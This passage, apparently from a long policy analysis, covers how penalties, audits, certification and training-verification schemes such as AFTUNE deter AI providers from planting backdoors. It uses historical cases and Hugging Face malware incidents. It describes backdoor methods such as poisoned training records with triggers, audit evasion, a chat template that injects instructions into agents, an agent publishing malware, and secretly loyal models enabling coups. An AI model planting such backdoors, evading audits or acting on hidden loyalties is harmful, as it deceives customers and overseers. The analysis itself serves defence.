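Both documents are still useful after a discovery. If Snoogle signed the file, it cannot plausibly claim that somebody altered the classifier after delivery, as Newag's spokesman suggested hackers had done to its trains. If the list of components is false, the bank can sue over a written lie. Proof of origin therefore raises *q* somewhat and leaves *p* almost unchanged.

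Process certificates cover a provider's methods and records. Several AI companies, including Anthropic, hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. An outside auditor checks that the company has procedures for tasks such as assessing risks and controlling data. These procedures may make it harder for an engineer to tamper with a model unnoticed, but a company whose managers want a backdoor can have the same procedures.

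Certificates of behaviour depend on tests of the finished model, so they can miss the same things as the audits that failed to find secret loyalties. They also give providers an incentive to make models that behave well only during the test, as Volkswagen did with its cars. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), it is still notoriously difficult to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

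### BSAFE and PIP

A product can meet a standard and still contain a backdoor if the backdoor is in the standard. In 2004 the American company RSA Security made a generator called Dual_EC_DRBG the default source of random numbers in BSAFE, a cryptographic library it sold to other software makers. Programs use these random numbers to create secret keys. The US standards agency, NIST, adopted the generator as a standard two years later.

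Dual_EC_DRBG relies on two published constants. Anyone who chose them together could keep a secret number linking them and use it to predict the generator's future output after seeing about 32 bytes. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007. BSAFE still kept its official validation, because the testing laboratories checked whether software implemented approved methods correctly, and this method was approved. Makers had to use the published constants to get their versions of the generator validated.

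In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden pointed to the National Security Agency (NSA) as the source of the weakness. RSA told customers to stop using the generator, and NIST later removed it from the standard. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10m to make the generator the default, but RSA denied ever knowingly weakening a product. Validation had also missed an ordinary bug that made the generator completely unusable in another library, OpenSSL.

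The certificate made BSAFE's customers more confident in the product, but it did not make this weakness more likely to be discovered. The certificate may also have made intent harder to prove, because RSA could say it had followed a government standard.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) lied to its certifier, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which had approved PIP's quality system for breast implants filled with medical-grade silicone. For about a decade, PIP filled most of its implants with cheaper industrial silicone. TÜV announced its visits in advance, so PIP staff could hide the evidence. It made eight visits between 1998 and 2008 without discovering the fraud.

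French health inspectors uncovered the switch in 2010, after surgeons had reported unusually many ruptures. By then, some 300,000 women around the world had the implants. PIP's founder was sentenced to four years in prison. The company went into liquidation, leaving victims little to claim from it, and many of the women sued TÜV instead. One argued that TÜV would have discovered the switch if it had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine products or read business records, although they had to act on signs that something was wrong.

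The EU has since changed its rules to require certifiers of medical devices to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of the product. An AI auditor could similarly buy access to a provider's online service under another name and check whether customers get the same model that the provider submitted for testing.

### Certificates that attract the dishonest

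A dishonest company may want a certificate more than an honest one does, because customers have better reason to doubt it. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, measured this among websites. TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, sold seals that sites could display to reassure visitors about privacy. Edelman compared TRUSTe's members with about half a million other popular sites, using data from SiteAdvisor, which automatically tested websites for spam, harmful downloads and scams.

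Of the sites with a TRUSTe seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of those without one. The difference remained after Edelman controlled for popularity and site type, and when he looked only at sites that offered downloads or asked for users' details.

A seal should make a customer more confident only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one:

Pr(seal | trustworthy) > Pr(seal | untrustworthy).

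In Edelman's data, about 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with about 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A customer who knew this should have treated the seal as a mild warning.

TRUSTe relied heavily on companies' descriptions of their own practices, and the companies it certified paid its fees. One report that Edelman cites found that TRUSTe had withdrawn only two certificates in ten years. None of the 3,416 complaints since January 2003 had led it to require a change at any member site. Its early members were mostly respectable, which gave the seal a good reputation that less respectable sites could then benefit from by paying for certification.

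TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the findings. It said 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and every site it certified had to make changes first. It had a fair point about the comparison, because its rules covered privacy and did not forbid, for example, sending members hundreds of emails a week. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But in 2014 TRUSTe settled an FTC complaint that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it claimed to carry out.

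A stricter rival, BBBOnLine, did better, with only three untrustworthy sites among the 287 it certified in the data (1%), although the sample was too small to rule out chance. BBBOnLine evaluated applicants in detail, built up a backlog and eventually stopped accepting new applicants. An AI certifier may also have to choose between examining a few models properly and selling many seals.

### The Gujarat experiment

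The best evidence on how to make auditors more honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required its most polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. The rules barred auditors from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their licence for false reports. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. An audit could cost as little as $200 to $300, often less than it would have cost to take the measurements, so some auditors were probably inventing them.

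Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants and randomly assigned about half to the new arrangements, which had four parts:

- The regulator's scheme assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
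- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

The researchers also had engineers repeat readings at some plants under the old system to see how honest its auditors were. At those plants, 29% of audits falsely reported that the plant met the pollution standard, often with a reading just below the limit. Under the new system, false reports of compliance were 80% less common. Even auditors who worked under both systems at once made fewer false reports under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

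In response, the plants cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a moderate amount compared with the usual variation between readings. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. In 2015 the regulator reformed the whole scheme and required random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

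The four parts were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how well random assignment or higher pay would work alone. AI audits are also harder to check. The engineers could measure the same chimney again and get the right answer, but if a second AI auditor also finds nothing, both may have missed the same backdoor. A regulator could address this by sometimes giving auditors models in which it had planted backdoors, and paying them according to how many they found. This would reward hard work, but the auditors would learn to find only the kinds of backdoor that the regulator knew how to plant.

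### Audits of frontier AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for auditing the companies that build the most capable, or frontier, AI models. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much auditors can see and how much they have to take on trust. Its cost estimates are very rough, and its dates for the upper levels assumed heavy investment from early 2026.

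| Level | Access | What auditors assume about the company | Estimated cost | Expected to be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to months of queries to several versions of a model, and a few internal documents | Its statements are largely true | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| 2: moderate | Months of partial access to the model's internals, with records, interviews and samples of training data | It is not actively deceiving them, and the samples are representative | $1m or more | Early to mid-2026 |
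| 3: high | Several years of full access to models, data and staff, with continuous monitoring | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Continuous checks of computer hardware, tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | It may take any opportunity to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

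Audits at the two lower levels could miss a provider that deliberately hides malicious behaviour. According to the plan, auditors at level 1 cannot detect "any intentional concealment", and at level 2 they would miss sophisticated fraud. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They judged that the upper two levels were not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

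The lower levels would still be somewhat useful. If a rogue engineer planted a backdoor, management would have no reason to deceive the auditors, and a sample of the training data might contain the poisoned examples. Level 1 auditors also collect written statements from the company. If Snoogle signed one falsely saying it had built in no hidden behaviour, and expected its customers to rely on it, the bank would have good evidence of deceit and could claim damages above the cap.

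Even at level 4, auditors would not find a backdoor that no feasible inspection can detect. They would have to catch Snoogle making it, for example by finding an unrecorded training run or getting a tip from an employee. The plan includes rewards for whistleblowers and a recommendation that auditors draw adverse conclusions if a company withholds information without a good reason.

Brundage and colleagues would also forbid fees that depend on the audit's result, but they point out that an auditor may still be lenient with a company in the hope of being hired again. At level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. Many people qualified to audit a frontier AI company own shares in one, so they would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they examine.

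Snoogle is too small to afford most certification and audits. The bank pays it $3m a year, and a level 4 audit could cost more than that. A large AI company could spread the cost over millions of customers.

### Audit duties in law

In July 2026, Illinois passed the first American law requiring independent audits of large AI developers. It covers companies with revenue above $500m that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The audits, which don't begin until January 2028, will establish whether a company has substantially complied with the law. Because the law is about preventing catastrophes, the audits would not cover a model that quietly favours one vendor.

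The company will choose and pay its own auditor, as the plants did in Gujarat before the experiment. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result, but the law has no provision for assigning auditors at random or repeating their tests. The maximum penalty is $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones, which is at most 0.6% of a covered company's annual revenue.

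These audits may help prove wrongdoing more than they help detect it. A company must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. The law firm Cooley warns clients in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) that findings may become evidence in lawsuits and "roadmaps for regulators". That helps investigators, but it also gives a company a reason to prefer an auditor who writes little down.

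Other states are regulating auditors first. In September 2026, California's governor signed laws that set up a framework for bodies that assess AI systems and a register of AI auditors (StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026)). The laws will forbid unregistered firms from offering AI audits, and Virginia is studying a licensing system, as Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports. Registration lets a state remove dishonest auditors from the register, which gives auditors a reason to be honest.

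Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit each year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. A similar audit of Snoogle's classifier could reveal a constant bias against one ethnic group, but it would miss a backdoor that applicants had to trigger.

From December 2027, the EU's rules for credit systems will require a conformity assessment, but Snoogle would carry it out itself. The AI Act requires an outside assessor mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need outside assessment. Snoogle's declaration would not make the bank more likely to find the backdoor, although a false declaration would expose Snoogle to a fine.

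### Auditable fine-tuning

Auditors would have to take less on trust if the provider had to leave evidence of every training step. *Trusting What You Cannot See*, the paper that described a malicious employee poisoning training data, also presents AFTUNE, a system for producing such evidence. It covers fine-tuning, or further training an existing model for a particular purpose. The customer supplies the data and settings, and the provider does the computing without revealing the model's weights.

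AFTUNE works in four steps:

1. The provider publishes a hash of the base model, and the customer records a hash of the training data.
2. The system divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few steps of training. The provider stores the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends the customer their hashes.
3. The customer then chooses some blocks to check. The provider has already sent the hashes, so it cannot tidy up the blocks it now knows the customer will examine.
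4. A trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot tamper with, recomputes those blocks and reports whether the results match.

A provider that cheats in *k* blocks, when the customer checks a random share *π* of them, is caught with a probability of about

1 − (1 − *π*)^*k*.

One published attack used 1,401 poisoned examples, which would affect at least 22 groups of training steps. Checking 10% of the blocks where data enters the model would expose the attack with probability 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%. The next table gives the paper's calculations for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and 2,048 training examples.

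| Cheating by the provider | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half of the training steps | 5%, at random | 99.3% |
| Poisons 10% of the examples | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
| Poisons 10% of the examples | 10% of the blocks where data enters | 97.8% |
| Alters 10% of the weights directly | 50%, at random | 50.0% |

Random checking guarantees a minimum chance of detection, which an audit that scores well on known backdoors does not. Any tampering has to affect at least one block, so the chance is at least *π*, provided the change is larger than ordinary rounding errors. AFTUNE can also raise *q*, because a mismatch is evidence that an outsider can check if the provider signs its hashes. Suppose the customer can then prove the case nine times in ten. With a $400m penalty, checking 6% of the blocks would give an expected penalty of at least 0.06 × 0.9 × $400m = $21.6m,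 just enough to deter a $20m scheme.

The overhead is moderate. Recording the evidence made training 11% to 36% slower for the two language models tested, and took 131 to 304 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 examples. Checking one block took between 21 seconds and about two minutes. By comparison, a purely mathematical proof that a 13-billion-parameter model has computed its answer correctly can take up to 15 minutes for a single token (a word or part of one).

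AFTUNE can check a model's answers in the same way, but it has to tolerate small mismatches because different machines round numbers differently. At a low precision that many AI systems use, these mismatches were about as large as some changes that could flip an answer, so the paper recommends higher precision for checking answers.

The largest gap is that AFTUNE assumes the base model is trustworthy. If Snoogle planted a backdoor before publishing the hash, every later check would still pass. Checks would also pass if the customer's data was already poisoned when the customer recorded its hash. A flaw in the trusted hardware would undermine the whole system. The paper also assumes that a single detection would permanently destroy trust in the provider. Many customers stay with suppliers after a scandal, so a large contractual penalty would be a more reliable deterrent.

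### Proof-of-learning

Proof-of-learning schemes aim to show that a provider did the training it was paid for. In an early version, the provider saved its progress at intervals, and a checker reran the steps that changed the model most. Other researchers broke this scheme. Training involves random choices, so the checker had to accept small differences, and a cheating provider could keep its fakes within that margin. It could also keep them out of the steps that the checker would pick.

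Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, try to make cheating unprofitable, a more modest goal than making it impossible. The provider has to use random seeds assigned by the scheme, where a seed is a starting number that fixes all the later random choices. Rerunning a stage with the same seed should give almost exactly the same result, so the checker can allow a much smaller margin of difference. The checker reruns randomly chosen stages, and the provider cannot predict which.

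Rechecking takes a smaller share of the computing as training gets longer. If the provider pays a deposit about as large as its reward, the checker needs to rerun only roughly the same number of stages however long training lasts. For example, rerunning three stages would add about 3% to the computing if training had 100 stages, and 0.3% if it had 1,000. Without a deposit, the number of reruns grows slowly with the length of training.

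Checkers may be tempted to approve everything without looking, especially if cheating is rare. Zhao and colleagues address this with a "capture-the-flag" system, which gives checkers something to find, and so a reason to look, even when every provider is honest.

The scheme deters providers that cheat to save on computing, but Snoogle would do all the training and earn its $20m elsewhere. If it tampered with one of 100 stages and the checker reran three at random, it would have a 3% chance of being caught. Losing a $3m fee and a $3m deposit would then cost it only $180,000 on average. These checks could deter Snoogle only if the penalty for failing one were far larger or the checker reran far more stages.

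The assigned seeds might be more useful against Snoogle than the checks. The white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues depend on tampering with the random numbers used in training. If the seeds also fixed the model's initial weights, and Snoogle had no say in choosing the seeds, it could not tamper with those numbers without leaving a training stage that a checker could expose.

### When the provider supplies the expertise

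Both schemes check that the provider followed a specified training procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore thought such proofs best suited customers who rent only computing power, because those customers can write the procedure themselves.

Most customers also pay the provider to decide how the model should be trained. If the bank asks Snoogle to choose which data to buy, how to prepare it and what kind of model to use, a perfect proof would show only that Snoogle had followed its own instructions. Snoogle could, for example, buy 5,000 extra loan records and add a few hundred false ones in which applicants who request sums ending in 13 always repay. Training the model on those records exactly as specified might be enough to produce the backdoor.

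The proof would still rule out secret changes to the weights and tie Snoogle to a particular set of records, which investigators could examine years later. The bank would benefit sooner only if someone independent reviewed the recipe. Snoogle may refuse because its methods are trade secrets, although it could let a reviewer read them on its premises. The bank could instead hire one firm to design the classifier and another to train it. Each could then check the other's work, and unless they colluded, it would be harder to plant a backdoor without leaving evidence. But the bank would have to pay two firms, and the designer could still choose poisoned data.

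## Providers that penalties do not reach

Snoogle is a company with an address, assets and customers, so a court can punish it and a bank can stop buying from it. Some providers have nothing that a court or customer can take away, and others want something so much that no fine would outweigh it. For these providers the condition *p* × *q* × *S* > *G* fails, often because of a single term, and improving the other terms does little to deter them.

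### Crypto AG

The Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to governments from 1952 until 2018, and spies secretly owned it for most of that time. According to Swissinfo's *No official outcry in Swiss Crypto spying affair*, the founder, Boris Hagelin, needed money, and his friend William Friedman, an American codebreaker, helped him find investors on the understanding that Hagelin would consider American interests. The Americans could not break Crypto's first Swiss-made machine, so the company wrote a handbook recommending weak settings. Later it made strong machines for Switzerland, Sweden and the NATO countries, and weak ones for everyone else.

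When Hagelin withdrew in 1970, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence agency, the BND, bought the company through middlemen. They could then instruct its engineers directly, and they read secret messages from more than 100 countries.

Several people came close to exposing the scheme. In the 1970s one of Crypto's own engineers told Swiss army officers and a former prosecutor that the company was deliberately making weak devices, but the investigation produced no result. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto salesman, and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying. Crypto fired him after his return, and he told journalists that the Iranians suspected a backdoor. Swiss police interviewed more than 20 people in 1994, also without result.

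From 1993, the Swiss foreign intelligence service knew who owned Crypto AG. According to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), it used this knowledge to decrypt foreign messages and did not tell the responsible minister. The officials best placed to expose the scheme were therefore benefiting from it.

When journalists published proof in February 2020, there was no company left to punish, because Crypto had gone into liquidation in 2018 (Swissinfo, *Swiss intelligence benefited from CIA-Crypto spying affair*). The United States declined to comment, and the countries it had spied on said very little, perhaps because complaining would have meant admitting their own negligence. Swiss prosecutors investigated whether Crypto had lied in its applications for export licences, but dropped the case that December. They accepted that somebody had tampered with the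 devices, but reasoned that because Swiss intelligence was involved, the people responsible for the exports must have thought them legal.

Andreas Linde, a Swedish businessman who bought Crypto's international business and name in 2018, suffered more than the CIA did. He said he knew nothing of Crypto's past. The Swiss government suspended his company's export licences, and in 2020 the company announced more than 80 redundancies.

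For decades *q* was close to zero because nobody could prove what many people suspected about Crypto. When proof arrived, *S* was also close to zero, because courts rarely judge what foreign states do in secret and a spy agency has no customers to lose. A fine could not have cancelled *G*, which was intelligence rather than money. The CIA and BND used Crypto's machines to gather intelligence on the Iranian hostage crisis and the Falklands War, and would probably have kept the company going at a loss.

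States can still punish one another with sanctions or by expelling diplomats, and a hostile government might face a harsher response than the CIA did. But an agency that wanted to plant backdoors in AI models could copy the CIA's scheme by buying a small provider through middlemen.

### Orders from a government

A government can also use a provider that it does not own. Suppose that refusing a government's demand would cost the provider *C*, in fines, lost contracts or a withdrawn licence. Complying earns it *G* − *pqS*, and refusing earns it −*C*, so the threat of punishment now keeps it honest only if

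*p* × *q* × *S* > *G* + *C*.

With the original figures, Snoogle's expected penalty is $40m. If its government paid nothing for a backdoor but could cancel $50m of contracts, Snoogle would comply. The government could also lower *q* by classifying the evidence and lower *S* by declining to prosecute.

American, British and Chinese law all contain powers that might be used this way. In the United States, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets a special court order companies to give secret technical help with surveillance. American courts have not settled whether they can make a company write new software. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write software to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple fought the order in public, and the FBI dropped the matter when someone else unlocked the phone.

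Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets a minister, with the approval of a judicial commissioner, order a telecommunications operator to maintain the ability to remove encryption that it has applied. The operator must not reveal the order without permission. In early 2025, newspapers reported that Apple had received such an order for its customers' encrypted backups. Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption in Britain instead of building a way around it.

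China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work, and to keep secret what they know about it. The law also requires the agencies to respect people's rights, and lawyers disagree about how much a company must do. But a Chinese company has no independent court in which to contest a demand, and no major Chinese company is known to have fought the authorities publicly, as Apple did in the United States.

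None of these laws mentions hidden behaviour in AI models, and there is no public evidence that any of the three governments has ordered a provider to add it. Because of the laws' secrecy rules, a foreign customer would probably not hear of such an order. Apple's resistance suggests that a company with many foreign customers has a reason to refuse, since it could lose their business if they learned it had complied. This is weak evidence, because a company that complied secretly would not appear in the public record.

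### Anonymous publishers

Hugging Face and similar sites let people publish models without proving who they are. If a site removes a malicious model, its publisher loses only a free account, so *S* is close to zero unless somebody can identify the publisher.

Removing accounts did little to stop a campaign that began in September 2026. The security company Pluto Security found 31 malicious model pages under seven Hugging Face accounts, according to *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* ("They wanted to run Qwen2 but ran a crypto farm") (Antipov, 2026). The pages advertised small test versions of the language model Qwen2, but the files used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. The models had more than 32,000 downloads, although not every download led to an infection. Hugging Face removed the first accounts after complaints, but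 19 new pages appeared a few days later.

The operator's main wallet received only about $5,000, which is a poor return for a crime that could lead to prison but enough when nobody knows whom to arrest. Comments in the code and the hours of activity suggested that the operator spoke Chinese, but investigators learned nothing more about who it was.

Anonymous publishers can also fake the signs of a good reputation, so they have less to lose than an established provider that may have spent years earning trust. In May 2026 a copy of an OpenAI model reached the top of Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. The copy came with a program that stole passwords. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) concluded that the download figure was almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that had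 "liked" the model, 657 had names that appeared automatically generated.

AI agents make it even easier to start again. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an agent that published a fake model on 24 November and returned under a new name five hours later. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the agent's pages that day, and there was no sign that the agent had stolen from anyone. The agent had tested its malware on its own machine, and so published its own password and the key to the AI service it ran on. Such mistakes can raise *q*, because somebody probably paid for that service.

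Few uploaded models are malicious. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, scanned 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between late March and early May 2026. They found 41 malicious ones, or about one in 2,600, and described two of these as real-world malware. One gave an attacker remote control of the victim's computer. It had 108 downloads in three days, and none of the site's own scanners flagged it. The attacker's server was a rented Amazon machine in Singapore, according to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), so the researchers reported it to Amazon as well as to Hugging Face, which removed the model.

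These cases mostly involve malicious code distributed with a model or in place of one, rather than hidden behaviour that a model learned in training. The case closest to a backdoor comes from *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), which reports a scan of all 3.27 million public model pages on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models from two publishers, with 2,428 downloads in total. One publisher had tampered with the chat template, a small program that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads. If the user's message contained a certain phrase, the template secretly added an instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script.

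Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November. But KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found an identical copy of one, with 173 downloads, on Ollama, another site for sharing models. Both scans looked for suspicious code, text or data, so neither would have detected a backdoor in a model's weights. The scans show that anonymous publishers are willing to attack their users, but not how many have used the hardest methods to detect.

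The sharing site itself does have a name and assets, and Hugging Face has had more at stake since Nvidia bought it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, questions how well Hugging Face enforces its content policy. American law largely protects such sites from liability for what their users publish, and EU law does so until they learn of something illegal. A site could require publishers to prove their identity or leave a deposit, which would raise *q* and *S*, but this would also drive away many of the hobbyists who share models for free.

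### Few assets, or none within reach

A provider that can afford to pay fines or damages can still avoid paying them if its money is in another country. Courts generally refuse to collect another country's fines. Compensatory damages are easier to enforce abroad, but the claimant usually has to persuade a court there to recognise the judgment, and that court may refuse to enforce punitive damages.

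For example, the American company Clearview AI built a facial-recognition service from photographs it had collected online. Between 2022 and 2024, regulators in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands fined it about €95m in total for breaking privacy law. Clearview has no office in the EU and argues that EU law does not apply to it. By late 2025 it had reportedly paid none of the fines. The Dutch regulator said it was looking into holding the company's directors personally liable.

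If Snoogle moved all its assets to a country that ignored British judgments, the bank could still withhold its $3m annual fee. But if that was all it stood to lose, Snoogle would profit from a $20m scheme even if it were certain to be caught.

European law tries to give regulators and victims someone in the EU to turn to when a provider is based elsewhere. The AI Act requires foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, though most free and open-source models are exempt. Under the Product Liability Directive, people harmed by a defective product from outside the EU can claim compensation from the company that imported it. An importer with money to lose has good reason to check its supplier. A representative gives regulators a contact but may have few assets of its own.

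A foreign provider that wants to keep selling in a country can lose future sales there, even if it owns nothing the courts could seize. Being based abroad mainly protects providers that sell little in the country or plan to leave.

It also protects individuals who stay at home. American prosecutors charged several Volkswagen managers over its emissions software. One manager, Oliver Schmidt, was arrested at Miami airport in January 2017 on his way home from a holiday and later sentenced to seven years in prison. Martin Winterkorn, the former chief executive, denies wrongdoing. Prosecutors charged him in 2018, but he was in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States.

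### Insiders

A penalty on the company may not deter an employee, because the employee does not pay it. If *g* is what an engineer would gain from planting a backdoor and *s* is what the engineer personally would lose, deterrence requires

*p* × *q* × *s* > *g*,

where *q* is now the chance of proving which person did it. Snoogle's $400m does not appear in this condition at all. As in the earlier example of an engineer offered a $2m bribe, the law may have to threaten prison.

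Companies don't always help prosecutors find the culprit. A firm may prefer to let an employee resign quietly, especially if a trial would frighten its customers. In 2015 the US Justice Department announced that companies would earn credit for cooperation only if they identified the individuals responsible. This gives a firm a reason to investigate its staff, although its managers may be tempted to blame a junior engineer instead of themselves.

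Internal controls raise *p* and *q* for an insider much more than an outsider's tests could. A company can require a second person to approve every change to the training data, so an insider would have to deceive or recruit a colleague. It can also keep activity logs that the people recorded in them cannot delete. If something looks wrong, it can examine the training data as well as the model. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed.

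Some people who study secret loyalties add that defenders need to catch each culprit only once. A researcher caught planting a loyalty can expect to be fired, prosecuted and shut out of every leading AI company, which makes a second attempt much harder.

Being barred from the industry would be a severe penalty for a well-paid researcher, even without a prison sentence. Suppose it would cost the researcher $800,000 a year for 20 years, which is worth about $6.8m today at a discount rate of 10%. The expected loss would outweigh a $2m bribe if the chance of being caught and identified were above about 29%.

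Barring someone from the industry works only if other employers know about it. Financial regulators in Britain and the United States can ban individuals and publish their names, but AI has no comparable system, and an employer that passes on an unproved suspicion risks a lawsuit. A ban also does little to stop a foreign intelligence service, which can recruit another engineer. It is hard to apply to a founder or chief executive, who may control the logs, the investigation and the decision to call the police.

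### When success cancels the penalty

Punishment normally comes after the offence, once the authorities have had time to investigate, so it is no threat to someone who will control the authorities if the offence succeeds.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to obey them. That check would disappear if AI systems could do this work better than people. The scenario depends on AI far more capable than any that existed when the paper was written.

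Davidson and colleagues describe secret loyalties as one route to a coup. In their scenario, the head of an AI company tells its AI systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models pass the loyalty on to their successors, and no other human needs to know. Eventually the army buys military systems built by the loyal models. The systems pass the army's security tests and later carry out a coup. Davidson and colleagues think leaders of AI projects pose a greater risk of this than foreign adversaries or government officials do, and that a successful coup leader might use AI to stay in power indefinitely.

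Let *v* be the chance that the attempt succeeds and *V* what power is worth to the person who seizes it. Even if failure always led to punishment, the threat would deter them only when

(1 − *v*) × *S* > *v* × *V*.

If the chance of success is 30%, *S* has to be more than about 43% of *V*. But the worst the law can do to a person is imprison them for life or, in some countries, execute them, and some people want power badly enough to risk that. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempted coups between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. Most of the plotters must have known they could be imprisoned or killed if they failed.

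One reply is that an attacker who plants a loyalty in a model risks being betrayed by it, even if no court can punish them. The attacker succeeds only if the model acquires exactly the loyalty they intended. If it only appears loyal, it may betray them after they give it control of an army. Davidson and colleagues accept this possibility, writing that a coup that relied on deceptive AI systems might succeed for a while, until the systems seized power themselves.

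Experiments give this reply mixed support. In 2025 researchers showed that training can have unintended effects when a language model they had trained on examples of insecure code also began to say, on unrelated subjects, that AI should enslave people. But the narrow loyalties that Lamerton and Roger planted mostly stayed within the conditions they had chosen. An attacker who saw these results might become overconfident, because a loyalty that holds up in tests could still fail once the model has real power.

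Others object that many attackers would accept the risk of betrayal. They suggest somebody might take a 90% chance of losing control to AI for a 10% chance of commanding a loyal superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Betrayal would make failure worse, but the risk of it does not deter someone who values success enough. Such a person need not be purely selfish. Davidson and colleagues mention people who believe something terrible will happen unless they take control, and who might think it irresponsible not to try.

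*S* has an upper limit but *V* may not, so the practical way to prevent such attempts is to reduce *v*. An audit helps only if it finds the loyalty before the model has enough power to act on it. Davidson and colleagues recommend security measures that hold even against a company's senior executives. They also want governments to buy military AI from several independent providers and to ensure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. They suggest that leaders might consider seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity, so these measures could stop some from planning to.

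### The providers that remain

Deterrence should work best on a company that sells under its own name, wants to keep selling for years, and operates in countries where courts can reach its money. The company also needs controls that stop one employee from changing a model unnoticed, and there must be no government with both the power and a motive to turn it against its customers. Many vendors of software for credit decisions, recruitment or medical records probably fit this description. Snoogle does too, unless its owners plan to close it next year.

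Penalties deter the largest AI companies less than their wealth suggests. These companies have reputations, assets and a great deal of future business to lose, so customers have some reason to trust them not to take a vendor's money to bias a purchasing assistant. But their models are used in so many offices and government departments that spies have more to gain from corrupting them, and their leaders are the people Davidson and colleagues worry about most. The same company could therefore refuse $20m to cheat its customers, for fear of losing them, and still plant a backdoor on secret orders from its government.

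## Excluding suppliers before any wrongdoing is proved

A customer who fears that a foreign government may secretly instruct a provider can do little to punish the provider afterwards, but can refuse to buy the model. The customer can base this decision on risk alone, without finding hidden behaviour, tracing it to anyone or proving intent.

Let *h* be the extra chance of serious harm from one supplier's model compared with the next-best supplier's, *H* the cost of that harm, and *V* how much more the first model is worth to the customer. Exclusion makes sense when

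*h* × *H* > *V*.

Suppose Snoogle's classifier would earn the bank $1m a year more than a rival's, and a backdoor would cost the bank $50m. If the extra risk of a backdoor from using Snoogle is 1% a year, the bank expects to lose $0.5m a year and should keep Snoogle. At 3%, it expects to lose $1.5m and should switch. An army that could lose $5bn of equipment to a sabotaged targeting system should give up as much as $5m a year to avoid an extra annual risk of one in a thousand.

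Exclusion can therefore protect a customer even from a supplier that no penalty would deter, but only if the customer knows whom to exclude. A ban on American and German suppliers would not have kept Crypto AG's machines out of Iran, because the company appeared to be Swiss. A ban on Chinese models could likewise miss one inside an American product, such as Cursor's Composer 2.

### Exclusion in American law

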